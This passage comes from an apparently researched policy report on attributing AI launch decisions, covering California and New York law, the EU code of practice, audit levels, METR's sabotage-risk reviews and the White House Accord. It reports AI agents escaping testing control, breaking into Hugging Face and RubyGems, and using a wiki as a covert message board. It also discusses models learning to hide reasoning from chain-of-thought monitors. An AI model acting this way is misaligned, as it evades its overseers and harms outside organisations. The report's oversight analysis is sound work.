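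California's largest case against an AI developer so far relies mainly on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July breach of Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation of the competition law, plus court orders, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

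The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the competition law bans unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a breach of another statute can therefore support a claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and both allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The older law may be more convenient, since it isn't confined to catastrophic risk, and 400 violations of it would carry the same penalty as the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

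The suit concerns testing and containment, and only indirectly launches, but it suggests how hard it is to get internal records even with legal powers. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. According to the complaint, the company has responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. None of these would show what staff recommended to executives. The office did learn that OpenAI had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

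OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the state could ask for messages about OpenAI's decision to pause some of Astra's training after the breach. These might show whether safety staff proposed the pause or executives imposed it.

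Private groups are trying a similar approach. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders rather than penalties. The case could also reveal internal documents, though probably not soon.

### New York's version and federal preemption

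New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when it passed in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended text follows SB 53 closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like California, New York does not require companies to publish who recommended what before a launch, so the act will add little evidence for attributing launch decisions.

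SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning where Congress has displaced state rules on the subject. This does not appear to have happened so far. In November 2025 Bonta joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposing a preemption clause that some in Congress wanted to add to a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the clause. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In the autumn of 2026 Bonta's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was still monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

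Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. A company could then have met California's requirements by signing the EU code, whose most detailed reports on models go confidentially to a regulator in Brussels. Lawmakers adopted only a narrow version of this idea, allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

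## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The code describes practices that a developer can adopt to show that it meets those duties.

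Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission calls it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the code's Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

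The other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. Developers must always consider four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

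### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not on the list. The safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models are capable enough, so the number of signatures overstates how widely it is used. If Meta offers such a model in the EU, it has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but it has not promised to write the reports that the code requires.

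The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o all came out before August 2025, so the code will provide little information about those launches.

### One launch under the code

The invented launch from the discussion of SB 53 shows what the code adds. In that example, the safety team asked for a cybersecurity filter and a month's delay, and one member thought the filter too weak. The company added the filter and launched on 15 March, two weeks late. A company that had signed the code would have gone through five steps:

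1. It sets its criteria in advance. Under Measure 4.1, its safety framework must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risks acceptable.
2. It assesses the risks by testing the model, working out how it could cause harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
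3. It applies the criteria with a safety margin, in case the tests missed an ability or users find a way around the safeguards.
4. It decides whether to proceed. Measure 4.2 allows a company to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
5. It sends the AI Office a Model Report, a confidential document on the model, its risks and the decision to proceed.

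The second assessment could be very useful for attribution. Suppose the company's framework treats an unfiltered model that can break into well-defended networks as an unacceptable risk. The unfiltered version planned for 1 March fails the first assessment, and the filtered version passes the second. The company's files then contain two dated judgements, with a safeguard added between them. A shortage of chips could explain the two-week delay, but not the failed assessment. If the product team had planned the filter for a year, the company would probably not have assessed an unfiltered version for release.

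However, the company writes the tiers. It could set them so high that the unfiltered model passes, or wait until it has added the filter before formally judging the model. Either way, the files would contain a single favourable result.

A developer could also change the criteria shortly before launch, because the code sets no minimum notice for amendments. But the developer must send the AI Office the unredacted new text and the reasons for the change within five business days of approving it. If the code had applied when Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, the AI Office would have had the explanation by 21 May, the day before Claude Opus 4 launched.

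Measure 4.2 covers a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, but the company must give the AI Office a Model Report only when it puts a model on the EU market. OpenAI therefore did not have to write one for GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model that also has no system card.

### What the Model Report must explain

On the decision itself, a Model Report must include:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
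- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside parties influenced the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators' input informed it
- any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow
- the reasons for choosing those evaluators, or a justification for using none

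The EU code of practice includes a clause on how a developer reached its launch decision, but the developer gives this account to a regulator instead of the public. California's lawmakers dropped a similar clause.

In a Model Report, Anthropic would have had to tell the AI Office "whether and how" Apollo Research's advice about Claude Opus 4 informed its decision, if Apollo counted as an independent evaluator. That disclosure could help show whether Anthropic acted on the advice, which the system card left unclear.

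The code has no matching requirement for a company's own safety staff. A company describing how it made its decision would probably mention an advisory group, but "leadership approved the launch after internal review" might be enough to comply. The AI Office can therefore expect better evidence of how outside testers influenced the decision than of how employees did, although employees do much more of the testing.

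It is useful for the company to state the conditions under which its reasoning would fail, because it commits to them before it knows what will happen. In the invented case, it might write that the risks would no longer be acceptable if attackers got past the filter in more than 1% of attempts. If researchers got past it in 5% of attempts in April, the company would have to update the report and explain the change. The result would also support the employee who had called the filter too weak, but the AI Office might never learn that anyone had objected.

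A company must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. An official with several dated versions could check whether the company's account of a launch had changed.

A company must give the AI Office the report by the day of the launch, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must still explain without delay why it went ahead with the launch. This makes it harder for the company to write its reasons after seeing how the public reacts, which is a problem with late system cards.

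### Responsible roles without named people

Under Commitment 8, companies must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk and describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Head of research or head of product |
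| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking this work, including assessing risks | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the work is adequate | Head of internal audit |

A company that follows this pattern is presumed to have assigned responsibility properly. A company may instead choose another arrangement that suits its structure.

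Knowing the role of the person who made a recommendation helps with attribution even if the person is not named. Suppose a record shows that "the head of research and safety" asked for more time before a launch. With invented figures, such a request might appear in 70% of cases where safety staff caused the delay and 50% of cases where they did not, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If the request came from a risk officer with no product to finish, the 50% might fall to 10%, and the ratio would be 7. An outsider who initially saw a 30% chance that safety staff caused the delay would raise it to 38% if the request came from the head of research and safety, or to 75% if it came from the risk officer.

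OpenAI reportedly planned in July 2026 to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. If that executive also had the role of monitoring systemic risk, OpenAI would lose the presumption and have to show that the arrangement was suitable. It could avoid this by giving the monitoring role to someone else.

Assigned roles also help an investigator know whose files to request, and they make missing documents more informative. If a company's framework requires the risk officer to assess every model, and there is no assessment from before a launch, the officer probably had little influence on that launch through official channels. But assigned roles don't show whose view prevailed, since the risk officer may have objected and been overruled.

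Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy risk culture. Possible signs of such a culture include staff being able to challenge decisions and reporting in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. These are examples, so a company does not have to run a survey.

### Records and public summaries

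| Record | How long the company must keep it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years after release | The AI Office, on request |
| Information on serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or the record, whichever is later | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, through incident reports |
| Processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk | No separate period given | The AI Office, on request |
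| Summaries of the safety framework and Model Reports | No period given | The public, when publication is necessary |

The duty to keep track of "key decisions" comes closest to requiring a decision record. However, Samwald and colleagues allow companies to leave this information scattered and compile it when the AI Office asks. A file that a company compiles two years after a launch, knowing how events turned out and what the regulator suspects, is much weaker evidence than notes made at the time. The AI Office would do better to ask for the original messages, if the company still has them.

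No measure in the chapter explicitly requires a company to record dissent or the options it rejected. In the invented launch, the company could leave out the recommendation to wait a month, the written objection and the option of releasing the model only to partners. But it would have to describe the filter's limitations, so the substance of the objection might reach the AI Office without any sign that an employee had raised it before launch.

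The public gets less, because companies have to publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must outline the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but it need not give the reasons for proceeding or explain how the company decided. Companies don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The longer system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic already contain more than the summary must include.

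### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission, through the AI Office, can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

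The Commission can also fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. This matters for attribution because an official who finds a vague sentence in a Model Report can ask a precise question, such as whether the safety team recommended a delay. The company may be fined if documents from a former employee or a court case later contradict its answer.

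The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, left these powers in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission was interested in how much access companies give outside evaluators and how they take outside safety recommendations into account. The second subject is close to the question of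 whether executives relied on advice, but it again concerns outsiders, not employees.

By October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about agents that broke into outside organizations, including Hugging Face. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. If OpenAI's answer lists the pause in Astra's training as a response to the Hugging Face breach, the company will find it hard to give a different reason later. But it could answer fully without saying who proposed the pause.

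The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December and could open formal probes that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of the questions reported so far is about who recommended changing a launch.

The extent of the AI Office's authority is also in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. Companies make many of their decisions to delay or cancel a model during testing. If the Act does not cover that stage, the AI Office may find it difficult to demand that a company explain why it never released a model.

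Incident reports could help to date such decisions. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and must describe what it has done or intends to do about it. But the Act doesn't clearly define how serious an incident must be to require a report. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on its agents' attack on RubyGems, a service for sharing software. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

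OpenAI did report an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that a Commission spokesman declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether it was late.

### Confidential or public reports

Companies have good reasons to want most of a Model Report kept confidential. It contains detailed test results, samples of the model's outputs, security measures and plans for the next six months, all of which could help attackers or competitors. Staff may also write more frankly if they don't expect journalists or a plaintiff's lawyer to read the report, though evidence on how much disclosure changes what people write would have to come from other fields.

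These reasons are less convincing for the description of how the company decided. The AI Office can seek fines, so company lawyers will probably read the draft carefully even if the public never sees it. An attacker would rarely benefit from learning that the safety team asked for a filter on 20 February and that the executives agreed on 3 March.

Confidentiality also limits who can check a company's account. Former employees such as Murati or Robinson can contradict a published statement about a launch they worked on, but they may not know about a statement made in a confidential report. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which helps, but someone who has never seen the report can only describe what happened and rely on an official to notice the discrepancy.

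Much depends on the AI Office's staff and their willingness to investigate. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team for checking the technical claims of every major developer, and reconstructing who persuaded whom before a launch would probably be a low priority. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

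Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, 高 reports. The AI Office has become more assertive since then, as its rejection of the volunteered documents shows. It has also appointed a scientific adviser to support its model testing, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. These steps mainly help the AI Office check findings, not their influence on launch decisions.

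A reasonable compromise would be to publish the description of how the company decided, with dates and roles, and keep the test details and security measures confidential. The code allows this but does not require it.

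## Outside audits of internal decision records

Even if a company's description of a launch decision includes dates and roles, it is still the company's own account, whether it is published or sent to EU regulators. Somebody has to check it against the internal files, and an outside auditor can do that without making the files public. Such audits are still rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outside assessors of AI companies mostly test models and give comparatively little attention to company governance.

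### What an auditor would look for

In the invented example discussed earlier, the launch slipped from 1 March to 15 March after the safety team asked for a cybersecurity filter and a month's delay. Suppose the team asked on 20 February and the executives agreed to the filter on 3 March. The company says its safety team changed the launch, and hires an auditor to check.

| Evidence | What the auditor checks | How it could mislead |
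|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts of the launch plan | Whether the filter was in any draft from before 20 February | The product team may have planned the filter in a document of its own |
| Release checklist (the approvals a model needs before launch) | Which teams had signed off by 1 March | People may sign late or without reading |
| Escalation log (concerns that staff passed up to managers) | When the safety team raised the problem, with whom, and what happened next | Staff settle many problems without an entry |
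| Meeting records | Whether the executives discussed the recommendation, and what else they considered | Minutes often give the decision without the argument |
| Separate staff interviews | Whether people from different teams give the same reason for the delay | People's memories adapt to how things turned out |

The model missed its launch date two days before the executives agreed to the filter, so something else had already delayed it. If the computing team had not signed off by 1 March, a shortage of chips probably started the delay, and the safety team may deserve credit only for the filter. If only the safety team's signature was missing, the case for crediting it with the delay too is much stronger.

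The auditor should also look beyond the official documents. Engineers who build a filter leave dated changes in the company's code. If the first change dates from the previous summer, the product team had probably planned the filter long before the safety team asked for it. Faking months of code history is also harder than rewriting a memo.

The auditor should interview each person alone and begin with an open question, such as why the model was late. Asking whether the safety team caused the delay would suggest an answer. The heads of product, computing and legal are as important to interview as the safety staff, because they know whether their own teams were ready on 1 March and have less reason to exaggerate the safety team's influence.

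An auditor can also find out how often the safety team asks for delays, which outsiders need to know to judge how much weight to give a single memo. The files for the last twenty launches, including those that went ahead on time, would give a rough estimate.

Journalists sometimes see internal records too, but only those that a source gives them. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing. An auditor could ask for the rest of the correspondence, including any warnings that the executives acted on.

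### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can give. At each higher level, the auditor sees more inside information and takes less on trust. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which carry out outside assessments, so their support for more of these assessments is unsurprising. But Brundage and colleagues also list what an auditor could miss at each level, including the highest, and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

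| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access to decisions | Ability to detect deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's written statements, an organization chart, interviews with key staff, and limited information on decisions about the audited system | Very little; the auditor largely takes the company at its word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, release checklists, escalation logs, and interviews across several teams | Catches negligence and cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
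| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any decision, with major ones reviewed as they happen, and continuous access to internal messages about safety | Catches most concealment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Meant to catch even a determined and well-funded cheat |

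Auditors start using decision records at AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor has a few weeks to examine one system and can note that a company requires safety review before launch. At AAL-2, the auditor has months and tries to establish whether people follow that rule, which requires files from actual decisions and interviews with the people who made them.

In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, an auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is a check that a model must pass before launch. This conclusion is about compliance, but a company could follow the gate perfectly at a launch where the safety staff changed nothing. An AAL-2 auditor would have most of the documents needed for attribution, but the contract would have to require attribution.

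An AAL-2 auditor works from samples and has to assume that they are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A deceptive company could remove an inconvenient memo before the auditor asked for the file. At AAL-3, the auditor sees major decisions as they happen, so the company would have to falsify its records before it knew which ones would matter. However, an auditor who watches a decision may influence it. If executives accept a safety recommendation partly because the auditor will read about it, their decision cannot be credited to the safety team alone.

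Even a small chance of deception makes an audit much less informative. As an example with invented figures, suppose an auditor reports that the files support the company's claim about its safety team. If the company kept the files honestly, the auditor would report this 70% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 14. An outsider who initially thought the claim was 30% likely to be true would then put it at 86%.

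If there is a 10% chance that the company has doctored its files, and an auditor reading doctored files would support a false claim 60% of the time, the overall chance that the auditor supports a false claim rises from 5% to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 10.5%. The ratio falls to 6.7, and the outsider's confidence in the claim ends at 74%. If closer access cut the chance of doctored files to 1%, that confidence would end at 84%.

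Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. For most disputes about a launch, AAL-2 would be a large improvement on a system card. AAL-3 would be justified mainly where outsiders had a specific reason to suspect that a company was falsifying its records.

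### METR's review of a sabotage report

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of an Anthropic report one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models take on their own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the two organizations worked.

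The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft report with the planned redactions. Soon afterwards, Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of an internal review by its Alignment Stress Testing team, so METR could read what internal critics thought of the argument. The stress-testing team had also criticized the assessment of Claude Opus 4's dangerous abilities before launch. METR received sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy.

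METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or reject with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and another was that it had withheld nothing researchers would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

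To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had been able to interview only one person by the time it published its review on 28 October, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The method was sound, but one interview is very little evidence. If an answer was wrong and each employee had a 20% chance of contradicting it, a single interview would miss the error 80% of the time. Ten interviews would miss it only 11% of the time, if the employees' chances of contradicting it were independent.

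Written follow-up questions worked better. In the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious reasoning out of that text, which people and monitoring software read for signs of misbehaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

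METR's influence on the report is easy to attribute here. Anthropic's first answer shows what it believed before METR asked, much as an early launch plan shows what a company intended. METR then asked its question, and Anthropic investigated and wrote the new text. Anthropic might have found the error anyway, but it had already completed the checklist without finding it.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or anything it relied on, such as the Claude Opus 4 system card. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or safeguards. This reply is narrower than the question, because an employee might have complained that the system card was misleading without alleging a breach of the policy. The reply also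 came from the company, and a frightened employee might not have complained at all.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed. The published report had addressed many of the removed issues, though METR may also have dropped some after hearing an explanation.

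Outsiders can't tell from any of this whether anyone changed a launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, three months before the official review began. METR assessed whether the report's argument was sound and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so the review gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw either model. To study the launch, METR would have needed the plans from before May and the messages that reached the chief executive.

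Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research about the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against deploying. METR used this access to assess sabotage risk. If it had also asked for the dates, it could probably have established whether Apollo's warning arrived before Anthropic put back the missing training examples.

### METR's reviews in 2026

Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted report to review, this time on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and published the two reviews together so readers can see how its opinion changed with the revised text. But METR again examined the argument about risk, not the decision to release the model. The model had already been public for weeks, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that experience.

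METR's next exercise, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and the companies provided a wide range of non-public information, such as how they monitored AI agents at work. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. The exercise was deliberately not tied to public releases and was not about launch decisions.

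METR had more editorial independence this time. The companies could decide what non-public information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. However, any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. METR also acknowledged sometimes omitting unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

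### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops AI under the name xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up four layers of checks:

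1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

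The deadline for hiring auditors is years earlier than the 2030 start date in the audit clause that lawmakers dropped from SB 53. But it is a month before the companies' deadline for settling the standards, so the first contracts may be vague about what the auditors should check. Stan notes that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

The audit's scope is also unclear. In the accord as Mascellino describes it, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, which may not include checking what executives do with the results. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works well even if its executives ignore every warning before a launch. The fourth layer is more promising. If the committee keeps a dated list of problems, with who found each one and when the company fixed it, an investigator could compare that list with changes to the launch plan.

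Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules on qualifications, but the gap is real. For example, nothing in the accord as she describes it would stop a company from having its controls audited by the firm that designed them.

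The published commitments do not require the companies to release the auditors' reports, and the accord has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball. State law may give the promises some force. If a large developer publicly misdescribed its audit, California could argue that the developer had broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns companies to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with their legal obligations and with what they tell regulators.

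### A tamper-evident record

An auditor who arrives a year after a launch needs to know whether anyone has edited the decision record since. A company can prove the record is unchanged by publishing a cryptographic hash of it on the day of the launch. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character string for a file of any length, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.

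The procedure has four steps:

1. The company assembles the decision record, adds a long random number and calculates the hash. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents by hashing likely versions of the file until one matches.
2. It publishes the hash on launch day, for example in the system card, and stores the file and the random number.
3. Later, it gives both to an auditor.
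4. The auditor calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

If the two hashes match, the file existed on launch day and nobody has changed it since. A dishonest company might try to prepare two files with the same hash, one flattering and one accurate, and choose later which to show. With SHA-256, the best known general method for doing this needs about 2^128 attempts, which would take roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

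A matching hash does not show that the file is true or complete. A company could leave out the safety team's objection on launch day, and the hash would still match the misleading record. Publishing the hash early still makes it harder to cheat, because the company doesn't yet know how the launch will turn out. It may, for example, keep an objection about a filter in the file because the objection seems harmless, only for attackers to get past that filter months later.

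Staff could help check for omissions. The company could hash each document separately instead of hashing one large file, then combine the hashes in pairs and repeat until a single hash remained to publish. It could then give everyone who submitted a document a receipt proving it was included. For a record of about 1,000 documents, a receipt would need only ten extra hashes. An employee who wrote an objection and received no valid receipt would know the company had left the objection out, and could tell the auditor.

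The company should also publish hashes on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, because hashes published only in system cards would leave out cancelled launches such as GPT-6.1 Astra. A schedule would also prevent the company from publishing hashes only for the launches it was proud of. The company could still refuse to open the file, so someone needs a contractual or legal right to demand access.

Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logs at AAL-4, but these are for computing infrastructure and are meant to detect things like hidden training runs. Protecting a decision record with a hash is far simpler and would cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to wait for AAL-4.

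### Who pays the auditor and who can publish

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues write that payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because an auditor may still expect an unfavourable report to lose it future work. They suggest public disclosure of financial ties, limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be inspected by an official body modelled on the one the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

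METR's account of the *Frontier Risk Report* suggests that an assessor can feel pressure even without a fee at stake, because a company can refuse access next time. Changing who pays would leave that pressure in place, but a legal right of access would solve the problem, as would a large enough group of companies that had promised to take part every year.

An auditor's bias usually runs in one direction, which helps with attribution. A company normally wants to hear that its safety process works, so readers should be more sceptical when its auditor finds that safety staff changed a launch than when the auditor finds that they did not. But a company being sued over harm from an earlier model may prefer a finding that nobody had warned of any danger.

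Confidentiality agreements are a separate problem. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR had to submit its 2025 review to the company before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR thought the check was reasonable because it understood that the purpose was to prevent leaks. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR broadly agreed with Anthropic in that review, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if an auditor concluded that executives had ignored their safety team.

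Auditors can keep sensitive material private without letting companies control the audit's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and the relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An attribution finding could be especially short. It would list the date of each recommendation and the role of the person who made it, the date of the decision, and the auditor's view of the rival explanations, none of which would help someone build a weapon.

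Letting companies withdraw from an audit silently is harder to excuse, because the published reports will then come disproportionately from companies that liked the results. The simplest remedy is to announce the participants before the work begins.

### Privileged and unrecorded advice

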